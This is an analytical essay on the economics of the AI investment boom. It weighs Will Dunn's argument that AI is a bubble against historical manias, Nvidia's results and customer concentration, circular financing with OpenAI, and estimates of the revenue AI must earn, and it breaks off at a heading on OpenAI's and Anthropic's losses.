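# Will Dunn on the economics of the AI boom and fears of an AI bubble

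## Dunn's case that AI is a bubble, and the earlier bubbles he compares it with

Will Dunn is business editor of the New Statesman, a British political weekly, where he writes about inflation, housing, the Bank of England and the cost of living. Since 2024 he has also argued that investment in artificial intelligence follows the pattern of earlier manias. The boom he describes began when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has grown considerably since he first wrote about it. Duncan Weldon (2026), in *Is the AI bubble about to go "pop"*, puts the big American technology companies' spending on chips, data centres and power at $450bn in 2025, with another $900bn planned for 2026.

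Three of Dunn's articles deal directly with AI investment. *When the AI bubble bursts* (6 August 2024) makes the general case. *How Nvidia broke the market* (4 September 2024) is about the company that makes most AI chips, and *Elon Musk is about to help himself to your retirement fund* (12 June 2026) is about the sale of shares in SpaceX and what it means for pensions. Two more articles from 2026 are mainly about politics and culture but take up parts of the same case. *The silent coup* (9 April) is about AI in the British government, and *At SXSW London, politicians and Paddington's dad take to the stage* (June) is a sketch of a technology festival.

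A bubble is a rise in asset prices that the assets' later earnings do not justify, usually followed by a collapse. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The heaviest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data-centre networks. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and American Affairs (2026) adds Oracle as a newcomer. Much of what they build is for large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate language and are the basis of ChatGPT and similar products.

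People who talk about an "AI bubble" often mean either that shares cost too much or that companies are building too much. *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, by the investment firm Acadian, argues that these complaints should be kept separate, since a company can overbuild while its shares stay reasonably priced. Dunn makes both complaints, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

### The argument of August 2024

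Dunn starts with Charles Darwin, who wrote to his cousin and financial adviser, Josiah Wedgwood III, in October 1852 that he had decided "with groans & sighs" to sell all his shares in the London and North Western Railway. He and his wife Emma had by then lost nearly £800 on them, which Dunn converts to £94,000 in today's money. Darwin had found his first train ride disappointing, but he bought railway shares, as thousands of others did during the Railway Mania of the 1840s.

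Dunn's next example is Isaac Newton, who lost the equivalent of millions of pounds in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, a craze for the shares of a trading company. John Lanchester writes in the London Review of Books that Newton recognised the bubble but got caught up in the excitement anyway. This supports Dunn's point that intelligence offers little protection against bubbles.

Dunn uses these cases to explain how bubbles form in general. Somebody discovers a real opportunity, and everyone comes to agree that it is the future. Investors put in money until prices no longer reflect what the assets are worth, and from then on prices depend on people continuing to believe the story. Dunn says the same happened to radio stocks in the 1920s, which he mentions only briefly and without figures, and to internet companies in the dot-com bubble, whose shares had fallen almost 80 per cent from their peak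 by October 2002.

He then tries to show that AI has reached the same stage. By March 2024, he writes, technology shares were as expensive relative to the companies' sales as at the height of the dot-com boom, and Nvidia alone had gained nearly $2.5trn in market value since ChatGPT appeared. Against these prices he sets a run of discouraging reports about returns:

- Goldman Sachs published the argument that few if any truly transformative changes would arrive within ten years.
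- David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calculated that the industry would need $600bn for each year of spending at the current rate.
- In a survey of 2,500 workers in four countries, 77 per cent said that the AI tools they had been asked to use added to their workload.
- OpenAI stood to lose up to $5bn in 2024, while Meta was giving away a competing product.

Dunn's last economic argument implied that progress in language models would slow. He says the models improved quickly between 2019 and 2022 because developers trained them on a growing share of the internet, and that by 2024 the developers had used nearly all of it. His source is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and early critic of the boom, who told him that the companies had "run out".

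This part of Dunn's case has aged worst. Weldon thinks AI shares are overpriced, but writes that generative AI undoubtedly works and that advances in early 2026 were large enough to drive down the shares of software companies whose products AI might replace. Simon Nixon, in *The AI Revolution is Arriving Faster than Anyone Anticipated*, finds that few people in the financial markets still doubt the technology's potential. Developers turned out to have ways to improve their models besides training them on more of the internet.

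### "Three times out of four"

Dunn devotes one sentence to his broadest evidence, a study of two centuries of technological innovations that he says found an investment bubble accompanied them three times out of four. He does not name the study, but his description closely fits *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues (2018).

Alina Sorescu's team took 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and examined the share prices of the firms behind them after each one went on sale. They defined a bubble as a rapid increase in stock prices followed by a decline, and found one in 73 per cent of cases, or about 37 of the 51. In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the press release for the paper, Sorescu says that earlier researchers had mostly relied on hindsight to identify bubbles, whereas her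 team used statistical tests. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it could support other industries, as smartphones support apps, and AI would score high on all three measures.

Dunn reports the headline figure of 73 per cent fairly. It is a sensible starting estimate. Someone who knew in 2022 only that a major new technology had reached the market could have put the chance of a bubble at around three in four. But the figure does not show when prices will peak, or whether they had already risen too far by August 2024. The sample also contains only major innovations, so the figure applies to AI only if AI is one too. Dunn goes on to describe generative AI as "a system for making weird pictures, lazy sales emails and bad essays", and if he is right, the sample is the wrong comparison group for it.

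He also leaves out a finding that complicates his story. Sorescu and colleagues calculated what shareholders earned, over and above a normal return, between the beginning of each bubble and its end. The figure was significantly positive. On average, then, people who bought before the rise and held on through the fall still came out ahead, and the paper concludes that the innovations added value to the firms and the economy in spite of the bubble. (The result is no comfort to anyone who bought near the top.)

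A price that soars and then collapses doesn't necessarily mean that investors were foolish. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi build a model in which nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While few firms use it, the risk is confined to those firms, and investors can spread it by holding other shares. If the technology succeeds and the whole economy starts to adopt it, they can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. Nobody can predict the resulting "bubbles", though they are visible afterwards. Pastor and Veronesi find support for the model in the spread of American railways from 1830 to 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005, which are two of Dunn's examples, or close to it.

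Jeremy Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026) offers a different count, which supports Dunn's case better. Grantham calls any asset class a bubble once its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. His investment firm, GMO, examined more than 300 such episodes and identified only a few as paradigm shifts, in which the old trend was no longer a guide to prices. Grantham starts with prices that are already far above trend and looks at what happened next, which is closer to what an owner of technology shares in 2024 needed to know. But his sample covers every kind of asset, and the evidence is persuasive only if one accepts GMO's trend line as the measure of an asset's value.

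### What Dunn thinks is different this time

Dunn mocks people who say that this time is different, but then allows that in some respects it is. He says the AI boom is bigger and faster than earlier ones, and cites Nvidia's rise, which exceeded the value of the whole FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest companies. He doesn't compare the boom with the size of the Railway Mania in its own day. He gives much more space to copyright and political power.

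Dunn's copyright argument is that the AI boom, unlike the railway boom, depends on material that belongs to other people. In March 2024 an interviewer asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its video generator on YouTube videos, and she said she was not sure. That June Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said that anything on the open web had been treated as free to copy since the 1990s. Dunn answers that property is still property even if other people can get at it, and points to the prosecutions of the file-sharing era. He sees a "dehumanising philosophy" behind the practice, but his evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called himself and his readers stochastic parrots (random generators of convincing language).

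American rulings since then have been mixed. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the AI company Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought under fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that protection to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library, and that September the company agreed to settle for $1.5bn, about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, found for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that the market for their books had been harmed. He added that authors with better evidence might win.

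The rulings support part of Dunn's charge, since at least one leading company did acquire pirated books. But Anthropic's settlement equals only about a third of one per cent of the $450bn that Weldon counts in technology companies' spending for 2025. Costs on that scale will not end a boom, though much larger awards might. In Britain the copyright question was still open in June 2026, when Dunn heard the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, say of the government's early attempts to settle it that "we got it wrong".

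Dunn also contrasts the political power of AI companies with that of the railways. Many Victorian politicians owned railway shares, he observes, but parliament never agreed that railways might threaten the existence of humanity. AI executives gain access to prime ministers partly by saying that their product could be that dangerous. By his account, AI stocks produced almost all of the wealth that the world's richest people gained in 2023, so he predicts that "the billionaire class will simply not allow" the bubble to pop.

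His later reporting adds evidence of AI companies' access to government. In *The silent coup* he describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, presented AI to ministers as a solution to their problems. The government later spoke of a £45bn jackpot for the public sector and set aside £2bn in new funding for AI. In *The UK Government's AI Obsession is a Big Risk* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he notes that the former prime minister Rishi Sunak has since taken work with Anthropic and the former chancellor George Osborne with OpenAI.

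None of this establishes his prediction. Rich owners can lobby for contracts and friendly laws, but they cannot make everyone else keep buying shares, and Dunn never explains how they would stop a fall. Prominence in Washington can also hurt a company. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia's shares dropped 7.8 per cent, a day after senators questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

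Political backing might matter more to how much damage a crash does. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* summarises work by the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner, who find that bubbles started by politicians, for instance by changing taxes or regulation, hurt economies more than those started by new technologies. Japan stagnated for decades after its property and share bubble of the 1980s, whereas no long slump followed the dot-com crash. The AI boom began with a new technology, but that becomes less reassuring the more governments do to inflate it.

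### 24 July 2024

The dot-com crash began on 10 March 2000, but nobody knew it at the time. Dunn recalls that a week later the New York Times was reporting that the Nasdaq had bounced back. On 24 July 2024 the Nasdaq-100, an index of a hundred large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost a trillion dollars in market value, and Dunn suggests that people may come to remember that date in the same way.

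The trillion-dollar figure is right; Eve Maddock-Jones gives the same one in *US equities suffer worst day in two years as Nasdaq loses $1trn*. Linking the loss to AI is also reasonable, since Fortune (2024) reported that investors' main concern was runaway AI spending by the hyperscalers. But AI is an incomplete explanation. Tesla, which had been discounting its cars, was among the biggest drags on the market, falling 12 per cent after its quarterly profit dropped by 45 per cent.

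The date did not turn out to be the start of a crash. Firstpost reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of shares on the same exchange, closed that day at 17,342. About 28 months later, on 4 December 2026, it closed 39 per cent higher at 24,187, after a sharp one-day fall. In the dot-com crash, technology shares had lost almost 80 per cent of their value after 31 months.

The Nasdaq-100 peaked at 31,361 in October 2026. It ended November at 27,065, still up 7.2 per cent on the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026) reports that it closed at 26,895 on 4 December, which was 14 per cent below the peak. A report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled contributed to that day's losses. Dunn had been expecting this kind of disappointment two years earlier.

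Some forecasters think the main downturn is still to come. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* that the consultancy Capital Economics had made that prediction in February 2026. After chipmakers' shares fell sharply that June, its economist James Reilly told clients that the volatility was "evidence of excessive froth", in a note quoted by Fortune (2026). The Composite would have to fall a further 28 per cent to return to its close on 24 July 2024. Someone who bought at that price would still be comfortably ahead after an ordinary bad year, but would lose heavily in a repeat of 2000.

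### Useful technologies, ruined investors

The best reply to Dunn's analogy is that his history is right, but a technology can succeed even when its investors lose money. Darwin lost money on the London and North Western Railway, but the trains kept running. The internet "changed everything", in Weldon's words, although the Nasdaq did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015. Lanchester describes the usual sequence as a flood of money, then doubts, then a crash, and then the gradual arrival of what had excited the speculators. He is sure that AI is a bubble, but he thinks Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is reasonable to call it an "industrial" one, which leaves something behind when it pops, as the railway bubble did.

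Some economists go further and argue that the mania itself can be useful. Randall Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, notes that a company's research benefits society far more than it benefits the company, so firms left to themselves do too little of it. A craze that brings capital into a fashionable technology may make up some of the shortfall, at the expense of the people who bought the shares.

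Dunn does not really dispute this. On the podcast in May 2026 he granted that taking up canals, railways and factory production early had made a small island "a much bigger economic presence on the world stage". That concession is compatible with the claim in his 2024 essay that investors have overpaid, which could be true of a technology as important as the railways. The essay's jibes about weird pictures and bad essays make a separate claim, that AI is not much use, which none of his precedents supports. Weldon's version of the worry leaves that claim out. He argues that even if AI works extremely well, the revenue cannot arrive fast enough to cover what the companies are spending.

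## Nvidia's rise and the companies that pay for it

Nvidia, which sells the chips, is the clearest winner from the spending so far. Dunn wrote two versions of *How Nvidia broke the market* a few days apart, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply in between.

Dunn wrote the first version around the company's results of 28 August 2024, before investors had reacted to them. He thought that figures above expectations might make Nvidia the world's most valuable company again. Revenue had reached about $10bn a month, more than double the level of a year earlier, but the shares fell 6.4 per cent the next day and kept falling. Dunn opens the version of 4 September with that drop, and explains that investors had already "priced in" the AI revolution. He also adds an American antitrust investigation of Nvidia as an example of news that could turn greed into fear. The subheading became gloomier too,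 though editors often write these. The August one credited Nvidia with rewriting "the rules of financial markets", while the September one refers to "an AI boom that may never happen".

Dunn's central argument in both is that investors around the world have bet on one technology and one company, and that most of that company's revenue comes from the other giants of the same stock market. He compares this to a roulette game in which "almost all the chips are bet on one square".

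To illustrate Nvidia's rise, Dunn writes that someone who put £100 into the shares in the week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have made a profit of around £700 by late August 2024. He also writes that the company added a record $227bn of market value in one day in February 2024. That figure looks like a slip, since *Nvidia adds record US$277 billion in stock market value* (Randewich and Singh, 2024) puts the gain at $277bn. Dunn makes another slip in the September version, where he says that Nvidia reached £2.56trn (about $3.3trn) "at the beginning of this year". Randewich and Singh give a value of only $1.96trn after the record day in February. Neither mistake damages his argument, and the first understates Nvidia's gain.

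### Why language models run on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has made graphics processing units, or GPUs, since the 1990s, at first mainly for computer games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of dots. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a GPU does thousands at once, whereas an ordinary computer's central processor works largely in sequence. A large language model produces text by multiplying long lists of numbers by enormous tables of other numbers. Training it means repeating this process on vast amounts of text and adjusting the tables each time. These simple calculations can also run side by side, so chips designed for games turned out to suit them very well.

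Dunn fairly calls Nvidia's rise "partly a matter of luck", but the company also prepared for the AI boom. Stephen Witt, who wrote a book about Nvidia, told Fortune (2025) that it developed GPUs for AI "without any users, without any customers".

An "economic moat" is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Dunn says Nvidia's moat is its combination of complicated hardware and the software developers use to build models on it. A customer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. Nvidia's gross margin gives some idea of how much this advantage is worth. In the quarter to October 2026, the company kept almost $75 of every $100 in sales after direct costs.

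A margin like that also gives large customers a reason to design their own chips. Google already does, although Dunn notes that it remains one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Nvidia's competitive advantage was still very strong in late 2026. The company expected a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

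### Good results and a falling share price

Dunn's own explanation shows why the fall of August 2024 made sense, although he says it "defied the logic of the market". A share price reflects the profits that investors already expect. Suppose a company earned £8 a share last year and everyone expects £12 this year. If it reports £11, profits have grown by more than a third, but the shares may still fall because investors had paid a price based on £12. Results lift a share price only when they beat expectations or lead investors to expect more in later years.

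Tully (2024), in *Nvidia investors are on top of the world*, warned in February 2024 that the company faced "brutal math" to justify its market value of $1.91trn. But Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3bn in the quarter to 25 October 2026 alone. Four such quarters would bring in $261bn, so the valuation that worried Tully was only about seven times the company's later annual rate of profit.

Dunn's remark that investors had priced in a revolution that "hasn't actually happened" should be judged separately for Nvidia and its customers. Chip sales did boom, by more than enough to justify Nvidia's share price in 2024. But Nvidia's profits come from its customers' spending, so they don't show that the customers have earned anything from the chips.

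The table gives Nvidia's revenue and market value at four dates.

| Date | Revenue in the latest completed quarter | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2024 | about $30bn | $3.1trn |
| Late October 2025 | $57.0bn | $5trn |
| 6 October 2026 | $96.2bn | almost $6trn |
| 23 November 2026 | $115.8bn | almost $4trn |

Data centres brought in about 93 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The peak value is from Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), which also describes the shares as close to their cheapest in years relative to the business, even at a record price. The last value, from Xinhua's *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026), follows a one-day gain of nearly $1trn, more than three times the record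 that impressed Dunn.

Before that gain Nvidia was worth about $3trn, roughly what it had been worth when Dunn first wrote about it, though its revenue had almost quadrupled. In August 2024 investors valued Nvidia at about 26 times its run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. After the rebound in November 2026 they valued it at less than nine times. This makes it hard to say that Nvidia's share price has simply become detached from its business. But the shares aren't necessarily safe, because shares in companies that go through booms and slumps often look cheapest just before profits fall, and Nvidia's revenue could fall if its customers are building too much.

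In November 2026, as in 2024, Nvidia's shares fell even though the company beat expectations. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported the results on the 17th, and the shares lost nearly 23 per cent that week. This time, the fall was only partly because good results were already priced in. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, had resigned on 12 November amid questions about national security. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the loss of value in the week of the resignation at about $800bn. When the board brought him back on the 23rd, the shares rose 31.5 per cent. Dunn worried about a market that depended on one company, and during Huang's eleven-day absence the market seemed to depend on him.

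### From a data centre to the index

If Microsoft buys $1bn of Nvidia's chips, it treats the purchase as capital spending and spreads the cost over the chips' useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation, which would be $200m if it expected them to last five years. Nvidia, however, records $1bn of revenue at once and about $750m of gross profit. The two companies' combined profits therefore rise in the year of the purchase, before anybody has earned anything from using the chips. Investors see the higher profits and pay more for Nvidia's shares, which lifts the main American index, the S&P 500, because it gives the most weight to the most valuable companies.

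If Microsoft then stops buying, Nvidia loses the revenue immediately, while Microsoft still has to record four years of charges for the chips it already owns. Dunn doesn't discuss this accounting, but it strengthens the case for his worry.

The sums have grown a great deal since he wrote. He says Meta and Microsoft each bought around 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 at about $30,000 apiece, or about $4.5bn per company. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers spent $60.1bn with Nvidia, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Weldon puts the big technology companies' planned spending in 2026 at $900bn, or $225bn a quarter, so very roughly 25% of it may be going directly to Nvidia. The rest pays for buildings, power and other suppliers' equipment.

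Dunn writes that "Nvidia's customers are Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon". That was always a simplification, and it has become less accurate. The $60.1bn from the hyperscalers was 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Other customers, including specialised AI cloud companies, industrial firms and governments, supplied $47.5bn, 195 per cent more than a year earlier. Nvidia reported $51.2bn of data-centre revenue for the same quarter of 2025, which implies that the hyperscalers' share was then nearly 70 per cent.

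Sales to direct buyers are still heavily concentrated. Three buyers, which Nvidia does not name, provided 16, 15 and 13 per cent of its revenue in the half-year to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. But direct buyers are often manufacturers that put the chips into servers for other companies, so these percentages do not show how much each hyperscaler spends.

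Dunn's description of the stock market holds up very well. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten companies, eight of them technology companies, make up 40 per cent of the S&P 500. The index lost roughly $8trn in the six weeks after its record of 6 October 2026. Nvidia's fall from almost $6trn to about $3trn accounts for more than a third of that loss. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 was down 1.5 per cent with an hour of trading left on 4 December, even though more of its shares had risen than fallen. Nvidia pulled the index down more than any other stock.

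A cut in spending by the four customers would certainly hit Nvidia. It might also leave Nvidia with goods it couldn't sell, since its supply commitments had risen from $279bn to $390bn by October, more than nine months' revenue at the current rate. The effect on the customers, and so on the wider market, would depend on why they cut. If they had found a way to run their models on fewer or cheaper chips, they would save money, and their shares might well rise as Nvidia's fell. If they cut because AI was not profitable, investors would mark down all five companies at once. Dunn writes as if this second case, which is the more dangerous one, were the only one.

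### Nvidia and OpenAI

The connections between Nvidia and its customers have become more complicated since Dunn's article. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The best-known example came in September 2025, when Nvidia said it would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI. According to GamesBeat, OpenAI would in turn buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips.

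Nvidia did not hand over the announced $100bn. It had signed a letter of intent with OpenAI, under which it would invest in stages as OpenAI brought new data centres into use. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30bn as one of several backers in an OpenAI funding round.

Suppose OpenAI spends $10bn of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its $10bn back as revenue, for chips that cost it about $2.5bn. In effect it has exchanged $2.5bn of goods for a $10bn stake in OpenAI, and whether that was a good deal depends on what OpenAI turns out to be worth. In practice the money often passes through companies such as Oracle, which buy the chips and rent OpenAI much of its computing. The sale is real, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer that pays out of its own earnings.

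Such deals do not explain Nvidia's growth, although critics sometimes write as though they did. If the whole $30bn came back as chip orders within a year, it would still be under 7 per cent of Nvidia's run-rate revenue. Nvidia has invested in other customers too, so the true share is higher, but most of its revenue must come from other sources. The larger problem is that bad news about one company now hurts the others. After the report of OpenAI's disappointing revenue on 4 December, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 per cent to a loss of 7 per cent in one day in Tokyo. Shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, fell 12 per cent in New York.

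### Profits, loans and weaker customers

Defenders of the boom reasonably reply that the hyperscalers earn large profits from advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud computing, so they can survive an expensive mistake. They add that finance from suppliers is not new, since carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and those sales are still real. Analysts at Barclays, quoted in the Associated Press's *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026), expected the risks facing the industry to make the build-out "slower and more selective rather than derail it".

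This argument is persuasive for Microsoft or Google, but much less so for the customers whose purchases are growing fastest. Lisa Shalett, an investment chief at Morgan Stanley, told Fortune that the companies Nvidia funds are getting "weaker" and that its support enables them to borrow. Unlike a car buyer, whose salary doesn't depend on the carmaker, a young cloud company repays its loans from the rent on its chips. If demand for AI falls, so will that rent, the value of the chips and the value of Nvidia's stake in the company. Telecoms suppliers such as Lucent ran into this problem around 2000, after lending to customers that went bankrupt.

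A company that overspends borrowed money, rather than its own profits, may have to stop building and sell what it has, and its lenders share the loss with its shareholders. Associated Press reported that high interest rates in the bond market were making borrowing harder by late 2026. Oracle's shares rose 12.3 per cent on 23 November after it announced that it had all the funding it needed for its contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, which investors had evidently not taken for granted.

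By Weldon's figures, the hyperscalers planned to double their spending between 2025 and 2026. Their revenue from advertising and office software grows far more slowly, so after another year or two of such increases, even they would rely much more on loans or on what their customers will pay for AI.

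## How much revenue AI must earn to repay the spending

David Cahn of Sequoia Capital has estimated every year since 2023 how much customers would have to pay to justify the spending on AI data centres. The $600bn figure in Dunn's essay comes from the second estimate, *AI's $600B Question*, which Cahn published in June 2024.

### Cahn's two doublings

Cahn starts with the run-rate revenue he expects Nvidia to reach, which his answer implies was about $150bn. He doubles this to $300bn because chips account for only about half the cost of an AI data centre, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubles it again, to $600bn, because the business that rents the computing, perhaps a start-up selling an AI product, needs to make money too. Cahn assumes that it keeps a gross margin of 50 per cent, charging its customers $2 for every $1 it spends on computing.

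The 50 per cent margin is an assumption, and in 2024 it included no profit for the cloud company that owns the data centre and rents it out. Cahn now describes the same margin as covering both the cloud company and the business that rents from it.

He also allowed for revenue that companies might already be earning, using what he called generous assumptions of $10bn a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5bn each for six others. Even after adding a few more companies, he found a shortfall of about $500bn. OpenAI, which had most of the visible AI revenue, was taking in $3.4bn a year.

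Dunn correctly ties the $600bn to each year of spending, but his statement that companies need this "to make any profit at all from the money they've spent so far" doesn't quite match Cahn's calculation. Cahn's figure is for one year's spending, not everything spent so far, and it already includes the 50 per cent margin. Revenue of $300bn would cover the data centres, though not the AI companies' staff and research.

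Dunn also leaves out Cahn's optimism about the technology. Cahn expected AI to create "a huge amount of economic value" and thought overbuilding would mainly hurt investors, since start-ups would benefit from cheap computing. His views support the claim that investors were overpaying, but not the claim that AI is useless.

### The comparison with oil and gas

For scale, Dunn says the whole American oil and gas extraction industry had revenue of $513bn in 2022, but he gives no source for the figure. He is comparing one country's industry with worldwide AI sales, which makes the target look somewhat more absurd than it is.

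Timing is a bigger problem. Cahn has since explained that his rule calculates the total revenue that one year's spending must generate over the equipment's lifetime. The oil industry earned its $513bn in a single year. If the equipment lasts five years, $600bn comes to $120bn a year, less than a quarter of the oil figure.

Dunn's comparison works if companies keep spending at the same rate. After five years they would have five years' worth of equipment in use at once. Each year's worth would have to earn $120bn a year, so the annual requirement would be $600bn. Dunn does say "at the current rate of investment", so his claim is defensible as a description of where the industry was heading, but AI did not have to earn $600bn in 2024.

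### The same sum in late 2026

Spending rose after 2024. In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) estimated that AI must earn $1.5trn in revenue to repay the spending, up from $840bn a year earlier. Cahn also reached this figure by doubling forecasts of about $750bn for the hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026, to allow for the margin.

Nvidia has since reported data-centre sales of $107.6bn in one quarter. Cahn has not published an estimate based on that quarter, but his rule would give $1.72trn. Four such quarters make $430bn, which doubles to $861bn and then to $1.72trn. Cahn prefers to use Nvidia's forecast for the coming quarter, which is $130bn for the whole company. That quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer notes, and adjusting for this gives about $1.8trn. Cahn thinks his method increasingly underestimates the revenue needed, because memory has become very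 expensive and more data centres use chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

The total is hard to judge without knowing how many years the companies have to earn it. The table shows what customers would have to pay at different margins and over different lifetimes, using the $861bn from the illustration as one year's spending.

| Gross margin | Total revenue needed | Per year, if equipment lasts three years | Per year, if equipment lasts five years |
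|---|---|---|---|
| None | $861bn | $287bn | $172bn |
| 25 per cent | $1,148bn | $383bn | $230bn |
| 50 per cent | $1,722bn | $574bn | $344bn |

The highest annual figure is more than three times the lowest. The figures in the table exclude interest and are calculated as if the whole data centre wore out when its chips did. Buildings last much longer than chips, so the true annual requirement is probably a little lower.

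If companies spent $861bn every year, the revenue they needed would add up as in the oil example. With a 50 per cent margin and a five-year life, customers would have to pay $344bn in the first year, $689bn in the second and $1.72trn by the fifth. Longer-lasting chips would delay the $1.72trn requirement without reducing it, but they would let companies cut their spending without losing capacity.

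Nobody knows how long the chips will earn good money. In 2024 Cahn expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to offer 2.5 times the performance at a 25 per cent higher price. Each calculation would cost half as much, so owners of older chips would have to charge less rent to compete, even if their chips still worked well. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* also warned that what hyperscalers are building now might end up "outdated".

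So far scarcity has protected the owners of data centres from much of this. Cahn wrote in 2024 that the chip shortage was over and that computing was turning into a commodity. He may yet be right, but in November 2026 Anthropic, a large customer, told investors that computing it bought on short contracts cost "significantly more" than computing under its long-term deals.

### JPMorgan's lower figure

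In November 2025, the American bank JPMorgan estimated that AI would need to bring in about $650bn a year in revenue to give investors a 10 per cent return. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's fund-management arm, equates this to $35 a month from every iPhone user, and calls it possibly feasible but "a high bar".

The fund managers describe the $650bn as a return on "current" AI investments. In the original wording, which Tom's Hardware quotes, it is a return on all the investment JPMorgan expected through 2030, and it has to continue "into perpetuity". That makes the estimate less demanding than Cahn's. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan had raised its forecast of AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1trn to $5.5trn. A 10 per cent return on $5trn is $500bn a year, so if the $650bn was based on about that much spending, only $150bn would remain for electricity, staff and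 replacement chips. That looks far too little if the chips need replacing every few years.

The bank said its "biggest fear" was a repeat of the telecoms boom, when companies laid fibre-optic cable much faster than paying traffic grew.

### What customers are paying

OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of the AI that people knowingly pay for. OpenAI is still privately owned, so its figures come from press reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives revenue of $3.7bn for 2024 and $13.07bn for 2025. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports $10bn for the third quarter of 2026.

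Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17bn for the same three months, up from $1.4bn a year earlier. Together the two companies were bringing in $108bn a year.

Cahn's four annual estimates add up to just over $3trn that customers must eventually pay for everything built since ChatGPT appeared. If what was built lasts five years, that is currently about $630bn of revenue a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about a sixth of that.

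Some of the hyperscalers' AI revenue cannot be added to this, because it would be counted twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing, Amazon can report $60 of AI revenue, but the law firm has still paid only $100. Only the hyperscalers' sales to other customers add to the total, such as an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to an office, or computing that a bank rents to run its own models. AI may also help Google and Meta sell more advertising, but nobody outside the companies can measure that well. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that cloud revenue was growing by more than 25 per cent a year, but describes what end users pay as "opaque".

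If the ten big companies on Cahn's original list earned the $70bn he assumed they would, the total would be about $180bn, less than a third of the requirement. They may well earn more by now, but to close the gap, the hyperscalers and everyone else would need more than $500bn a year from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

But revenue has grown much faster than the target. In June 2024 Cahn's $600bn target was about 176 times OpenAI's annual revenue. By the autumn of 2026 the target was $1.72trn, 16 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together. Cahn wrote in July that AI coding tools had given the industry a clearer way to make money, and that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. Dunn treated $600bn as obviously unreachable. It no longer looks that way, but the companies have almost tripled the target.

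### Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

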